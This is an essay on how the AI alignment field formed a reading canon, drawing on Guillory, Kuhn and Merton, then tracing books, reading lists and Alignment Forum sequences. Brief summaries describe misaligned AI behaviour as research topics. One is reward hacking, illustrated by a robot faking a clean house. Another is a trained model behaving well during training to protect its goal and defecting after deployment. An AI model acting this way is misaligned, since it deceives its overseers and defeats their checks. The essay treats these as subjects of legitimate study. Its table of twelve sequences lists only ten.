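# Reading lists, curated sequences and courses in AI alignment, and how they formed a canon

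## What makes a reading list a canon

AI alignment is research on making artificial intelligence systems pursue what their developers or users intend. Much of its literature first appeared on LessWrong, a discussion site that grew out of Eliezer Yudkowsky's blog writing, and on the Alignment Forum, which the LessWrong team opened in 2018 for technical research. The posts vary widely in quality and in how much background they require, and beginners cannot easily tell which to read first. Newcomers therefore usually start with a selection that someone else has made, such as a researcher's reading list or a course syllabus.

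A reading list becomes a canon when people in a field expect one another to know its texts and tell newcomers to read them first. The texts need not be right, or even especially good. Researchers may send beginners to an old essay they think is mistaken, because so many later writers were responding to it. A group takes time to form these expectations, so a list that one person has just posted is not yet a canon, however well chosen.

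### Archive, list and syllabus

People often use the words "list", "syllabus" and "canon" interchangeably. The literary scholar John Guillory put all three in the title of *Canon, Syllabus, List* (1992). It helps to add "archive" when discussing AI alignment, because the field developed on forums.

The archive is everything written on the subject, including the dead ends and the posts that nobody answered. A list is what somebody recommends from the archive. Its maker can easily add a fortieth title without removing any of the other thirty-nine, and may never learn whether anybody opened it. A syllabus is what a group reads by a set date. It has sessions and a set length, and participants who haven't done the reading will have little to say in the session.

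One has to infer a canon from lists and syllabuses, because it is not itself a document. In *Cultural Capital* (1993), Guillory called it an "imaginary totality of works" and argued that no complete and uncontested list of it exists at any time or place (a passage discussed in the U.S. Intellectual History Blog's *Allegories of Multiculturalism*, 2013). An essay is probably canonical if it appears on lists by people who disagree with each other and later authors refer to it without explaining it. An appearance on one syllabus is much weaker evidence.

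Even a syllabus is only indirect evidence of what happened in a course. *“Flipping” the History of Literary Studies*, in the Los Angeles Review of Books, discusses two scholars who reconstruct old literature courses mainly from syllabuses and course descriptions, and raises the question of how anyone can know what happened in classrooms decades ago. The outline of an alignment course likewise shows what the organisers assigned, but not whether participants read it or whether it changed their minds.

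### What fits into fourteen hours

The length of a syllabus has a large effect on which texts are selected. Suppose a course runs for seven weeks and requires two hours of preparation a week, or 14 hours in total. A 45-minute text would take up about 5 per cent of the course but more than a third of its week. If every week were already full, the organisers would have to cut about 45 minutes of other reading to add it, such as three short posts or one paper of similar length. At two 45-minute texts a week, the course could include 14 of them, with half an hour left each week for something brief.

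Organisers can work around the limit on required reading, but each option has a drawback. They can assign an excerpt, which may leave out the premises of an argument. They can lengthen the course, which makes it harder for people with jobs to take part. Or they can move a text from the core readings, which they expect every participant to finish before the discussion, to the optional further readings. Inclusion in the further readings is less of a distinction because that list can grow without limit.

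As the archive grows, a course of fixed length can cover a smaller share of it. If people in the field publish enough good writing in a year to fill 140 hours of reading, a 14-hour course has room for a tenth of it, and only if the organisers drop everything older.

In *The Matthew Effect in Science* (1968), the sociologist Robert Merton called people excluded by such a limit occupants of the "41st chair". The French Academy decided early on to have 40 members, and so had no seat for Descartes, Molière, Rousseau or Proust. Merton granted that some exclusions are errors of judgement, but a fixed number of places shuts out people of equal merit even when the judges make no errors. In an unusually talented generation, those shut out may outrank members from a less talented one. Reading lists also have limited space, so a text's absence from a 14-hour course is weak evidence that the organisers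 thought little of it, and the texts they included instead are more informative.

In alignment, the texts that compete for a reader's time often belong to different research agendas. A research agenda is a programme of work built on one view of what the alignment problem is and how to attack it. Agent foundations, associated with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), is mathematical and philosophical research on what agents are, and it typically produces definitions and proofs. Learning from human feedback is closer to engineering. People compare a model's outputs, and training pushes the model towards the ones they prefer. This works only as far as people can tell good outputs from bad ones, so research on scalable oversight looks for ways to supervise AI on tasks that people cannot easily judge unaided. Interpretability studies how neural networks work inside, so that researchers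 can examine what a model is computing as well as what it produces.

A researcher can consistently believe in several of these agendas. But spending 45 minutes on a theorem about ideal agents leaves less time for studying the inside of a neural network, and a beginner who read about only one of them would have an odd idea of what alignment researchers do.

### Guillory on schools

Guillory argues in *Cultural Capital* that schools turn a selection of works into a canon. He was writing about the quarrel in American universities over whether literature courses should include more works by women and by authors outside the Western tradition. In the preface, quoted in Snyder's (1994) review, he says that both camps had misconceived the debate from the start, and proposes to discuss the school, the syllabus and the curriculum instead of what the canon includes and excludes. In his account, works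 last for generations because schools keep reproducing them. Schools also control who gets access to these works, and students gain cultural capital from them, a term from the French sociologist Pierre Bourdieu for knowledge and ways of speaking that bring social standing.

On this view, the needs of teaching can determine which texts become canonical. One of Guillory's case studies, in Snyder's summary, concerns the New Criticism, a movement that taught students to read short passages very closely. Its rise helped make the modernist poets canonical and raised the standing of the seventeenth-century metaphysical poets. The same could happen in a course built on weekly discussion groups, where a text that eight people can argue about for an hour has an advantage over one that is correct but leaves them little to discuss.

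Guillory also thought that a syllabus can misrepresent its contents. His example was a Stanford course on Western culture. He argued that the books on it shared no fundamental set of ideas, that the course's designers had worked backwards from the notion of a single Western culture, and that students who read the books as expressions of that culture would misread them. A course with "alignment" in its title runs a similar risk if it assigns texts from four agendas in sequence and lets students take them for parts of a single argument.

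Guillory also held that a teacher begins a syllabus by selecting books she wants to teach, not by eliminating books from the archive. That sounds right for a first syllabus, but it is less true of later ones, because once the weeks are full, someone has to remove a text to add another.

The U.S. Intellectual History Blog objects that Guillory neglects canons made outside schools. Its main example is *Great Books of the Western World*, the set that Britannica published with the philosopher Mortimer Adler. The set's promoters had a definite list and tried to teach critical reading to people who were not enrolled anywhere. A reader of the blog replied that Guillory's subject is social standing, and that society still regards someone who works through all the Great Books without a degree less highly than someone who dozed through college. This reply may well answer the objection for literature,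 but it is weaker for AI alignment, where people made and followed reading lists on forums before any widely shared course existed. If texts became expected reading there without grades or degrees, then canons can form outside schools.

### Kuhn on textbooks

In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), Thomas Kuhn argues that a science consists of rival schools until it has its first paradigm, an achievement that the whole group accepts as a model for further work. Early in the eighteenth century there were almost as many views of electricity as important experimenters. Writers on optics before Newton shared no beliefs they could take for granted, so each had to rebuild the field from its foundations, and in their books they argued with the other schools as much as they examined nature. Then one school, Franklin's in the case of electricity, produces work that attracts most of the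 next generation. Members of the other schools either convert or find that the profession stops reading them.

Textbooks come after that, and researchers can then leave the foundations to them and write short articles for colleagues who already know the basics. When a later revolution overturns the settled view, writers revise the textbooks in a way that hides the change, because they mention only the parts of past work that look like contributions to present problems. Kuhn's example is Robert Boyle, whom chemistry textbooks credit with the definition of an element. Boyle was paraphrasing a traditional definition to argue that elements do not exist.

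Kuhn saw strengths as well as faults in this kind of teaching. He wrote that students of the natural sciences rely mainly on textbooks until their third or fourth year of graduate work, while students of history, philosophy and the social sciences also read original works and so constantly encounter competing solutions. He called the scientific training narrow and rigid, but also immensely effective at producing people who can solve problems within the paradigm. A student who does not have to reopen every old dispute gets to the research sooner, but she may not know that those disputes took place.

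Historians and philosophers have since disputed much of Kuhn's account. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Revolutions*, it is controversial whether any revolution in his strict sense has ever happened. What he says about textbooks can be true even if none has, because it requires only a group that has settled on a view and textbook authors who see no reason to spend a beginner's time on rejected views.

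### Merton on famous names

Merton's explanation is the Matthew effect, the tendency of well-known scientists to get disproportionate credit for their contributions while unknown ones get too little for comparable work. The name comes from the verse in the Gospel of Matthew about giving more to those who already have. Merton built the idea largely on Harriet Zuckerman's interviews with Nobel laureates, who were embarrassed to benefit from the effect. In *The Matthew Effect in Science, II* (1988), he repeated an admission that the original paper should have listed Zuckerman as a coauthor, which makes that paper an example of the effect it describes.

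The later paper also describes something close to a natural experiment. The biologists Richard Lewontin and J. L. Hubby published two papers back to back in one issue of a journal and swapped the order of their names between them. The paper with Lewontin's name first collected about 525 citations, and the other about 310. Lewontin was then much better known to the papers' audience of population geneticists, and Lewontin and Hubby attributed the gap to this. They may be right, but the papers also differed in content, since one described a method and the other the results of applying it.

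The behaviour of people with too much to read matters most for reading lists. Merton cited studies in which an individual chemist read only about half of 1 per cent of the articles in chemistry journals. Readers in that position look for cues, such as the author's name. In a study by the American Psychological Association, author identity accounted for between 15 and 23 per cent of psychologists' choices of articles, so most choices depended on something else. The effect may also reinforce itself, because readers expect more from a famous author, read with more care, and so get more out of the text. Merton told of a committee of the British Association that rejected a manuscript that was missing Lord Rayleigh's name, then found merit in it after learning that he had written it.

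Merton saw a benefit in this as well as an injustice. When a great deal is being published, a known name helps important work reach people quickly. He also wrote in the second paper that the gap between the famous and the obscure widens only until other processes dampen it. In *The Matthew Matilda Effect in Science*, Rossiter (1993) collected cases of women scientists whom colleagues and historians had ignored or denied credit. She proposed calling the pattern the Matilda effect, after the American suffragist Matilda J. Gage. A canon can repeat such omissions, because a list-maker cannot select an author whose work has already been forgotten.

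### What the accounts predict for a young field

None of these writers had anything like AI alignment in mind. Their accounts lead to different predictions about a young field with no departments of its own.

If Guillory is right, a field like AI alignment has plenty of recommendations but hardly a canon until somebody runs a course that many people take. After that, the syllabus would matter more than anything on a forum, and the organisers would choose readings to suit their purposes. If they started preparing people for different jobs, the readings would change even if nobody had refuted the old ones.

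Kuhn's account suggests several small canons, one for each school, with little overlap between them. Newcomers would read original papers and posts, since nobody could write the textbook yet. The canons would converge only once most of the next generation had adopted one agenda, and later introductions would leave out the other agendas or present them as early steps towards it. A shared syllabus that appeared while the schools were still arguing would be hard for this account to explain, because it would mean that teaching can create the appearance of agreement before research has produced any.

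Merton's argument implies that authors who became known first should keep their places on reading lists even when newer work is equally good. This effect should grow stronger as the archive grows and list-makers rely more on names they recognise.

If the best-known early author in a field disappeared from its main course, that would help to decide between Merton's, Kuhn's and Guillory's explanations. It would count against Merton's, unless an identifiable process had dampened the author's advantage. Kuhn would look for a rival agenda that had won researchers over, and Guillory for a change in what the organisers wanted the course to do. Citations in current research would help to separate these last two explanations. If researchers still build on the missing author's work and argue with the old texts, the course has changed more than the field has, which would favour Guillory's explanation.

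### Four instruments and three questions

Much of the selection in AI alignment has happened through forum libraries, newsletters, personal reading lists and course syllabuses. Any forum member can make a sequence, an ordered series of posts meant to be read together, but the site's staff decide which sequences are curated and featured in the library. Newsletters publish summaries of new work, some of which have been collected in databases. These leave out the least, because a summary takes only a minute or two to read and a database has no fixed length. Reading lists posted by individual researchers reflect one person's judgement and usually carry that person's name. Course syllabuses are fully subject to the 14-hour limit.

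The same questions apply to all of them: who chooses the texts, how the choosers revise their selection, and what they leave out. The choice might be made by a founder, a paid member of staff, a committee or the votes of forum users, and this bears directly on Guillory's claim that institutions make canons. Some choosers keep old versions where anyone can compare them, while others overwrite the page, which hides the changes, an effect Kuhn attributed to new editions of textbooks. Omissions are the hardest to identify, because a syllabus rarely comes with a record of the texts its makers rejected, let alone those they never came across. They can be as small as one paper or as large as a neighbouring literature. AI ethics research, for instance, covers present harms of AI such as bias, surveillance and labour abuse. It has its own venues, and the makers of an alignment course have to decide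 whether any of its texts belong in their 14 hours.

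## Books, blog sequences and research guides before 2018

Before 2018 there was no widely shared course in AI alignment, and a newcomer who asked what to read usually got an author's name or a list of textbooks. The oldest of these recommendations was the Sequences, several hundred essays by Eliezer Yudkowsky. He wrote the first of them for Overcoming Bias, a blog he and the economist Robin Hanson began writing in November 2006. According to the EA Forum, the effective altruism movement's discussion site, he reused these early essays in March 2009 as the first content of LessWrong.

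### Yudkowsky and Bostrom

LessWrong's regulars treated the Sequences as required reading. The site's old wiki carried a warning that without two of them, on mysterious answers and on reductionism, "nothing else on Less Wrong will make much sense". Yudkowsky, who wrote the Sequences, also looked after the wiki himself. In December 2009 he reversed other people's edits because they made readers click more often, and said he had a reason for his original page design.

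On 12 March 2015 MIRI released the essays as an ebook, *Rationality: From AI to Zombies* (2015), and put the number of posts at around 340. The release notice on LessWrong, also titled *Rationality*, has the exact contents: 333 essays from the two blogs, five older supplements and six new introductions. Readers could pay what they liked. The time was a bigger demand than the money, since somebody who read one essay a day would need eleven months, and a 14-hour course would leave about two and a half minutes for each. (Advice on this scale lasted. Around 2020 people were still telling newcomers to read the whole Alignment Forum.)

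Much of the book is about human reasoning, such as how to notice that an explanation doesn't fit the facts or how to give up a belief one is attached to. AI comes up more often in the later essays. A newcomer who started with this book would conclude that the alignment problem is hard mainly because it is hard to think about, and that most people who discuss it make mistakes they could learn to avoid.

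Nick Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford, wrote a more conventional introduction, *Superintelligence*, which came out on 3 July 2014 according to the EA Forum's *Superintelligence (book)*. The researcher Katja Grace ran an online reading group on it for MIRI. In the announcement, *Superintelligence reading group* (2014), Grace set a pace of about half a chapter a week from 15 September and promised summaries for people who had no time to read the book. The group lasted 29 weeks. It began with past progress and forecasts, then turned to how fast an AI might improve itself and whether one project could get decisively ahead of all the others. It then covered two claims from a 2012 paper by Bostrom, that highly intelligent agents can have almost any final goal and that most of them will still pursue certain common subgoals, such as acquiring resources. The group did not reach methods of control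 until week 13, or the problem of giving an AI good values until week 20. In the book's account, the danger comes from a future system far more capable than people, and readers have to accept a chain of arguments about that system before any technical work makes sense.

Grace's group had weekly readings and a place to discuss them, so it was closer to a course than anything else of the period. Comments fell from 233 on the first week's post to 27 on the last, at the end of March 2015, according to LessWrong's *Reading Group* index. The decline was uneven, with 11 comments in week 22 and 98 in week 23. Comments are also a poor measure of readership, and one participant wrote at the end that they'd had nothing to add but had found the summaries useful.

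Grace also included dissent. The final post, *Superintelligence 29* (2015), quotes Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at Baidu Research, who compared work on preventing evil AI to work on overpopulation on Mars. A commenter found this partly reasonable but objected that everyone would notice Mars filling up, whereas the point at which safety work becomes possible might be hard to see and might come too late. In the same thread, somebody asked for a good short summary of the case for caring about AI risk. One person was surprised that none existed. Another offered a write-up on long-term concerns in general, with AI risk as one example, but wasn't sure it was either good or short.

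### Training for research

Nate Soares wrote *A Guide to MIRI's Research* for people who already accepted the case for working on AI alignment and wanted to do so themselves. It recommended textbooks and papers, replacing an earlier list of courses by Louie Helm. Readers were to start with set theory, computability and logic, and probability, then pick one of MIRI's topics and study it in depth. Soares asked them not to "grind away for the sake of grinding away" and to drop any textbook they disliked. Apart from attending a workshop, the way to join MIRI was to make progress on its research agenda independently, and Soares thought the quickest start was to solve an open problem from its research forum.

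The guide presents alignment as a set of questions that nobody knows how to answer, even in principle. One concerns an AI that values only diamonds, meaning carbon atoms each bonded to four others. Its designers might hard-code a way to recognise carbon atoms. If the AI then learns from nuclear physics that atoms are made of protons and neutrons, it may no longer find any "carbon" in its model of the world and may start acting strangely in search of it. Another question concerns learning values from examples. If the training data contain happy people labelled good and sad people labelled bad, the simplest lesson may be that humans like smiling, human-shaped things, and the AI may start building tiny animatronic ones.

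Soares granted that theory often follows practice, but thought it unwise to rely on that with systems that might become superintelligent. He described MIRI's work as closer to pure mathematics than to practical machine learning. He assumed that readers already supported the mission, and referred doubters to *Superintelligence* and Yudkowsky's ebook.

MIRI left the guide online and added dated notes at the top as its advice changed. In September 2016 it noted that it had a second agenda, focused on machine learning, that the guide does not cover. By March 2019 it was telling programmers that they could apply for its workshops and engineering jobs without knowing its research, and in June 2022 it recommended starting with other resources instead.

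80,000 Hours, a charity that gives career advice, published Jan Leike's *AI safety syllabus* (2016) for undergraduates in mathematics and computer science. David Krueger, Jelena Luketina, Victoria Krakovna and others contributed. Despite its title, it is a list with no sessions or dates. Leike recommended textbooks by chapter, including the first 17 chapters of Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's standard AI textbook. He advised students to get a PhD in machine learning or a related field and turn to safety in its last year or two.

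That would take years of study, mostly in subjects any machine learning student would take. Leike called reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from a numerical reward, the most promising approach to general intelligence. He put formal logic among the "more remotely related" areas, while Soares considered it one of the basics. A student with one free term would have studied quite different things depending on which page she found first.

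### A list made from other lists

The Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) opened at the University of California, Berkeley, in August 2016. The Timelines wiki's *Timeline of Center for Human-Compatible AI* dates the publication of CHAI's *Annotated Bibliography of Recommended Materials* to around December. MIRI's *December 2016 Newsletter* (2016) reports that MIRI had "teamed up with a number of AI safety researchers" to help with the list.

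The compilers sorted the entries into 14 categories, from game theory to moral theory, and rated each from 1 to 5, with 1 as the highest priority. Readers could shorten the very long list by setting a threshold to hide lower-priority entries. One category, on cybersecurity, was still empty. Only three works in the section of broad perspectives got the top rating: *Superintelligence* (without four of its chapters), a 1951 radio talk by Alan Turing, and a book chapter that Yudkowsky published in 2008. The compilers also gave top ratings to technical work from competing agendas, including MIRI's paper on logical induction and a Berkeley paper in which an AI plays a cooperative game with a person who alone knows what counts as success.

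Inferring what people want has a prominent place in the bibliography. The compilers explain it with the example of a robot asked to keep the living room clean. Locking everyone out would keep it very clean, but nobody would want that. People know many such rules that they have never written down, so a machine may have to learn them from data.

Some of the list seems to have come from Leike's. Both pages recommend parts I to III of David MacKay's textbook on information theory and misspell his name as "McKay". Both also describe the same six chapters of Michael Nielsen's book on neural networks as "more entry-level". Copying a good list is sensible, but it means that a book's appearance on both lists doesn't count as two independent recommendations, which matters when counting appearances to identify a canon. 80,000 Hours later told its readers to use CHAI's bibliography instead of Leike's.

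Another work with a top rating from CHAI was *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), by Dario Amodei, Chris Olah, Jacob Steinhardt, Paul Christiano, John Schulman and Dan Mané. It covers five open problems. One is scalable oversight, and these are the other four:

- Negative side effects are damage that a system does on the way to its goal.
- Reward hacking is scoring well without doing the task. CHAI's compilers illustrate it with a cleaning robot that reprograms its own cameras to show a spotless house.
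- Safe exploration means trying new actions without trying disastrous ones.
- Robustness to distributional shift means coping with conditions unlike those in training.

A machine learning student could recognise all five as problems without holding any view about superintelligence, and could read the paper in an evening. That made it a far easier introduction than the Sequences or a pile of logic books. But someone who read nothing else might take alignment for a branch of ordinary reliability engineering and never meet the argument that a system much more capable than its designers poses a different kind of problem. MIRI was also moving towards machine learning. Its machine learning agenda of that year lists eight problems, one of them closely related to scalable oversight, and CHAI's compilers gave the agenda the same top rating as the paper.

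### What people credited in 2020

The best evidence on how much this reading mattered comes from a survey that Eli Rose and Claire Zabel ran between September and November 2020 for Open Philanthropy, a foundation that had given CHAI $5.6 million. Open Philanthropy asked advisers to name people whose careers looked especially valuable and who did, or wanted to do, work it considered important for the long-term future. That work included AI risk, but also biosecurity and building up the effective altruism movement. Of the 242 people invited, 217 responded, and they were each paid $200 for perhaps three hours of work. Many questions had fewer than 217 respondents.

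Respondents first described in their own words what had most increased the good they expected to do, and chose up to four factors. They then rated 34 organisations, written works and meeting places that Open Philanthropy had listed. Open Philanthropy turned the answers into four measures of influence and recommended giving them about equal weight, because each had faults. The wording of a question could change the result a lot. Open Philanthropy ranked first or second when respondents saw the list, and 13th or 15th when they didn't.

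Rose wrote in *Introduction & Takeaways* that organisations received 60–70 per cent of the reported impact across the 34 items, written works 20–30 per cent, and groups and discussion platforms 10–20 per cent. When direct contact with particular people was added as a category, the split became roughly 40 per cent for organisations, 30 for people, 15 for written works and 10 for groups. This second split uses only one of the four measures, the factors people named unprompted, and excludes the 62 per cent of those factors that fitted none of the categories, such as a supportive family. Written works therefore made up about 6 per cent of all the factors people named unprompted.

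Bostrom, Yudkowsky and Peter Singer stood out among individual writers, and Rose judged that their writing had mattered as much to respondents as some whole organisations had. The survey did not ask specifically what brings people to AI alignment, and Singer is a moral philosopher best known for his writing on global poverty and animals. Respondents reacted negatively more often to items associated with LessWrong and its "rationalist" community, though some of these items still had a large net effect.

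Rose thought that most of the influences dated from 2015 to 2018. The results therefore fit the period of these books and lists well, but provide little evidence about the courses that came later. They also reflect which introductions were available at the time, since someone who became interested in 2015 could not have got that interest from an introduction written later.

The survey's biggest gap is that it left out people who were put off the field. Rose called the results primarily data about success stories. Suppose that 1,000 people read book A, which persuades 20 of them to join the field but puts off 200 who would otherwise have joined. Another 1,000 people read book B, which persuades ten and puts off nobody. A survey of people in the field would make A look twice as influential as B, even though A left the field with 180 fewer people overall. Nothing in the survey indicates that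 the Sequences or *Superintelligence* had this effect, but the survey could not have detected it. It also could not show what respondents would have done without the book they credited. They might have found the field through a friend.

### The argument over the Sequences

Years later, people were still arguing about whether newcomers should read Yudkowsky. *Read The Sequences*, a post that was on the EA Forum by January 2023, says that people who came to effective altruism through university groups often dismissed the rationalist writing as weird or unimportant. Its main arguments for reading the Sequences are that many people doing valuable work came in through them, and that they teach habits a newcomer surrounded by clever people needs, such as noticing when one is repeating an argument without having examined it. The post mentions an estimate by the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah that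 only about 50 people in the world could make a case for alignment work that he would not consider clearly flawed, which, if roughly right, suggests that many people in the field were repeating arguments they had not examined.

The first objection came from a commenter who said that the Sequences pass on a packaged worldview and that readers would do better with the original sources. The commenter recommended, among others, a probability textbook, *Thinking, Fast and Slow*, and *Superforecasting* along with making a hundred forecasts of one's own. A defender of the Sequences, who had read at least part of nearly everything on that list, replied that it covered less than half of what the Sequences cover and left out AI risk and decision theory entirely.

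On AI risk, one critic named newer introductions by Joe Carlsmith, Richard Ngo, Ajeya Cotra and Holden Karnofsky, along with *Concrete Problems*. A philosophy student called Yudkowsky's philosophy weak and said he had reinvented compatibilism, the view that free will can coexist with determinism, under a new name. Another critic was not surprised that one man without formal training in physics, ethics or decision theory would make mistakes in all three.

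The defender conceded that MIRI's papers were probably better on decision theory, but not on alignment. Most of the defender's conversations with people who had arrived in the previous five years consisted of summarising essays from the Sequences, and the defender thought nothing else on the subject was "textbook shaped". Another commenter disliked most of the newer introductions because they gave readers little chance to test or build on their beliefs, and thought *Concrete Problems* was fine but skipped many steps.

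The critics have the stronger case on matters of fact. A reader who wants to know about evolution or free will should go to somebody who has studied it, and by 2023 the same was true of AI risk. It was much less true in 2016, when *Concrete Problems* was the only introduction the critics named that existed. It is harder to judge the claim that the Sequences teach people to reason better. The post offers its author's own experience, which is sincere but isn't enough to separate the effect of the essays from the character of someone willing to read 333 of them.

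## The Alignment Forum's curated sequences since 2018

In early 2018 a newcomer could choose between 333 essays, a philosopher's book and several years' worth of textbooks. That October the LessWrong team added a middle option by publishing three series of posts on a new site, the Alignment Forum. In these posts, researchers introduced their own agendas.

### From MIRI's forum to a shared one

The Alignment Forum replaced the Intelligent Agent Foundations Forum, which MIRI had set up around 2015. In LessWrong's *Announcing AlignmentForum.org Beta*, the team said the old site was difficult to maintain and made it hard to bring in new researchers. It also served only one approach, agent foundations, and the team wanted people with different approaches to talk to one another. According to the EA Forum's *AI Alignment Forum* page, the team announced the beta on 10 July 2018 and launched the full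 site on 29 October.

Oliver Habryka, LessWrong's lead developer, wrote in *Announcing the new AI Alignment Forum* (2018) that one of the core goals was to make it easier for new people to start technical alignment research. The plan combined introductory sequences with a route into the discussion. Only 50 to 100 people, from organisations such as MIRI, CHAI, OpenAI and DeepMind, could post directly. The site copied everything they wrote to LessWrong, where anybody could comment, and forum members could promote good comments and posts to the forum. People whose work members often promoted and upvoted became candidates for membership. One LessWrong user hated the "explicit status stratification" and asked the team to at least hide it.

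The team had also asked people invited to the beta what they wanted to read, and 34 answered. LessWrong reported in the launch FAQ that new theoretical research scored 4.4 out of 5 and new machine learning research 4.2. Posts that explained or summarised earlier research scored 3.7, which meant respondents wanted roughly one every two or three weeks. The forum's members, who were the people best able to write introductions, were therefore somewhat interested in reading them but more interested in new results.

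### What the best-known sequences taught

The team planned to release the three launch sequences over six to eight weeks, at about one post a day across all three. The first was *Embedded Agency*, by Scott Garrabrant and Abram Demski of MIRI. MIRI timed it to coincide with the launch (MIRI, 2018). The sequence opens with a robot that must achieve some goal in the real world and learn many things its builders don't know.

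Standard theory treats a robot like a person playing a video game, whose mind is outside the game and can't be changed by it. A real robot is part of the world it acts on. It is smaller than that world, so it can't hold a complete model of it, and it can alter itself or build successors. In "Embedded Agency", Garrabrant and Demski showed how ordinary reasoning about choices can fail in this position. Suppose an agent that can reason about its own program may take either $5 or $10. If it becomes certain that it will take the $5, then "if I take the $10, I get nothing" is true in formal logic, because its first half is false. The agent may therefore take the $5. The sequence mostly describes such problems and offers few solutions.

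Christiano (2018), in *Iterated Amplification*, collected 23 posts on one approach to scalable oversight. Paul Christiano was then at OpenAI. The method starts with an assistant simple enough for a person to check, and then repeats a cycle:

1. The person takes a question that is too hard to answer alone, splits it into parts and gives the parts to copies of the assistant.
2. The person combines the copies' answers into an answer to the whole question.
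3. Developers train a new assistant to produce such answers directly, without the slow process of splitting and combining.
4. The person starts again with copies of the new assistant and a harder question.

One post compares this with AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that searched ahead from each position and trained its network to predict the result of the search. The scheme works only if people can split hard questions into easier ones and if the assistants' small errors don't accumulate from round to round. Christiano presented both conditions as unsettled and devoted the last two of the sequence's five parts to the gaps and possible ways to fill them. He thought the intuitions behind the scheme might matter more than the scheme itself.

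In the first part of the *Value Learning* sequence, Rohin Shah, who was then at CHAI and also wrote the Alignment Newsletter, argued against ambitious value learning. *What is ambitious value learning?* defines this as learning an explicit utility function (a score for every outcome) from human behaviour for the AI to maximise. This is difficult because people make mistakes. Someone who loses a game of chess may have tried to win and played badly, or tried to lose and played well. The moves are consistent with both explanations, so an AI needs assumptions about how people make mistakes, and more data on their behaviour will not supply them.

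The second part is about whether an advanced AI would have to maximise a utility function. This matters because learning all human values is almost the only solution if one thinks of AI as pursuing long-term goals, as Garriga Alonso (2019) wrote in *Ambitious Value Learning*, the notice for a reading group in Cambridge's engineering department. The group discussed the first part in February 2019, less than four months after the forum opened.

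*Risks from Learned Optimization*, by Evan Hubinger and four co-authors, followed in 2019. Training searches for a model that scores well on some objective. The paper pointed out that this search may find a model that itself plans towards a goal, and that this goal may differ from the objective. For example, if every maze in training has a green sign at its exit, a model that looks for green signs will do as well as one that looks for exits, until somebody moves the signs. The paper called the problem of matching the model's goal to the training objective inner alignment, and the problem of choosing the right objective outer alignment. In the worst case, a model that understands it is in training behaves well so that its developers leave its goal alone, and stops behaving well once they deploy it. The paper's argument was theoretical, and it had no example of a trained model that did this.

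The sequences have different starting points. Christiano hoped to make present machine learning methods safe, while Garrabrant and Demski thought researchers were still confused about what an agent is. The organisers of the first shared course later assigned parts of several sequences together.

### How a sequence becomes curated

LessWrong's library lists curated sequences separately from community sequences, which members make themselves. The site's general FAQ defines curated sequences as sets of posts that the moderation team thinks are especially valuable and "ought to be included in LessWrong's intellectual canon". The FAQ gives no other criteria, and it does not describe a vote, a fixed term or a process for removing a sequence from the curated list.

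This statement is unusually open about a few people choosing a canon, but it describes LessWrong's library. The same team runs the Alignment Forum on the same software and database, so it probably applies the same judgement there. According to the AI Alignment Forum's *Welcome & FAQ!*, an independent board with representatives from alignment organisations oversees major decisions, but it is unclear whether these include the choice of sequences.

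The two libraries differ in that LessWrong's places a set of core readings above its curated sequences: Yudkowsky's Sequences, Scott Alexander's essays and Yudkowsky's Harry Potter novel. The Alignment Forum has no such tier and does not include the Sequences in its curated list. A newcomer who started at the forum could learn about alignment without reading LessWrong's founding texts, although Yudkowsky is prominent in two of the later collections.

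The argument for curated sequences is that forums sort posts by date, which makes good older posts hard to find. *Why doesn't the EA forum have curated posts or sequences?* makes this complaint about the effective altruism movement's forum and suggests LessWrong's curated posts and sequences as a partial remedy. Curation also keeps outdated posts visible unless someone removes them.

### The twelve sequences on the shelf

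A June 2026 copy of the AI Alignment Forum's *The Library* page lists twelve curated sequences. The first is Richard Ngo's *AGI safety from first principles*, a report from September 2020. Ngo was dissatisfied with the existing arguments that artificial general intelligence might threaten humanity, because the early ones had little to do with modern machine learning and the recent ones were short and scattered. Ngo rebuilt the case from four premises in about 15,000 words.

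Another sequence of 2020, on infra-Bayesianism, takes up the problem, from *Embedded Agency*, that an agent cannot hold a hypothesis that perfectly describes a world containing the agent. *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence* replaces single probability distributions with sets of them, and has the agent choose the policy that does best in the worst case the set allows. Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel, who posts as Diffractor, wrote it. Filan (2021) introduced Kosoy on a podcast as a MIRI research associate.

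Rob Bensinger of MIRI posted two collections. The first consists of largely unedited chats whose participants, according to MIRI, included Yudkowsky, Ngo, Christiano, Shah and Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy. Several of them disagreed with MIRI about how hard alignment is. The second, MIRI (2022), has 23 write-ups and conversations, including "AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities". Titles such as "Niceness is unnatural" and "Warning Shots Probably Wouldn't Change The Picture Much" give a fair idea of its tone.

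The three newest sequences all date from early 2023 and are the first in the curated list to deal mainly with language models or interpretability. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) treats a language model as a predictor of text. A developer could use it to predict, for instance, what a human alignment researcher would write after another year's work. The danger is that the model may treat an AI as the likely author of text from that date, and may predict what a malign AI would write. *Cyborgism* (Kees and Janus, 2023) proposes that people use language models to extend their own thinking and speed up alignment research, instead of building autonomous agents to do the research for them.

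The third, *The Engineer's Interpretability Sequence*, is by Stephen Casper, then a PhD student at MIT (Filan, 2023). Casper argues that interpretability is popular but has produced few tools that help engineers with real problems. This is the only curated sequence on interpretability, so the collection includes a critique of the subject but no introduction to it.

| Sequence | Author or compiler | Year | Affiliation then | Agenda or subject |
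|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI safety from first principles | Richard Ngo | 2020 | Formerly DeepMind | The case for risk |
| Embedded Agency | Abram Demski, Scott Garrabrant | 2018 | MIRI | Agent foundations |
| 2022 MIRI Alignment Discussion | Rob Bensinger (compiler) | 2022 | MIRI | Difficulty of alignment |
| 2021 MIRI Conversations | Rob Bensinger (compiler) | 2021–22 | MIRI, with outside participants | Difficulty of alignment |
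| Infra-Bayesianism | Alex Appel, Vanessa Kosoy | 2020 | MIRI research associate (Kosoy) | Agent foundations, learning theory |
| Conditioning Predictive Models | Evan Hubinger and colleagues | 2023 | Anthropic (Hubinger) | Safe use of language models |
| Cyborgism | Nicholas Kees, Janus | 2023 | Conjecture, a start-up (Janus) | AI-assisted alignment research |
| The Engineer's Interpretability Sequence | Stephen Casper | 2023 | MIT | Interpretability |
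| Iterated Amplification | Paul Christiano | 2018 | OpenAI | Scalable oversight |
| Value Learning | Rohin Shah | 2018 | CHAI | Learning human values |
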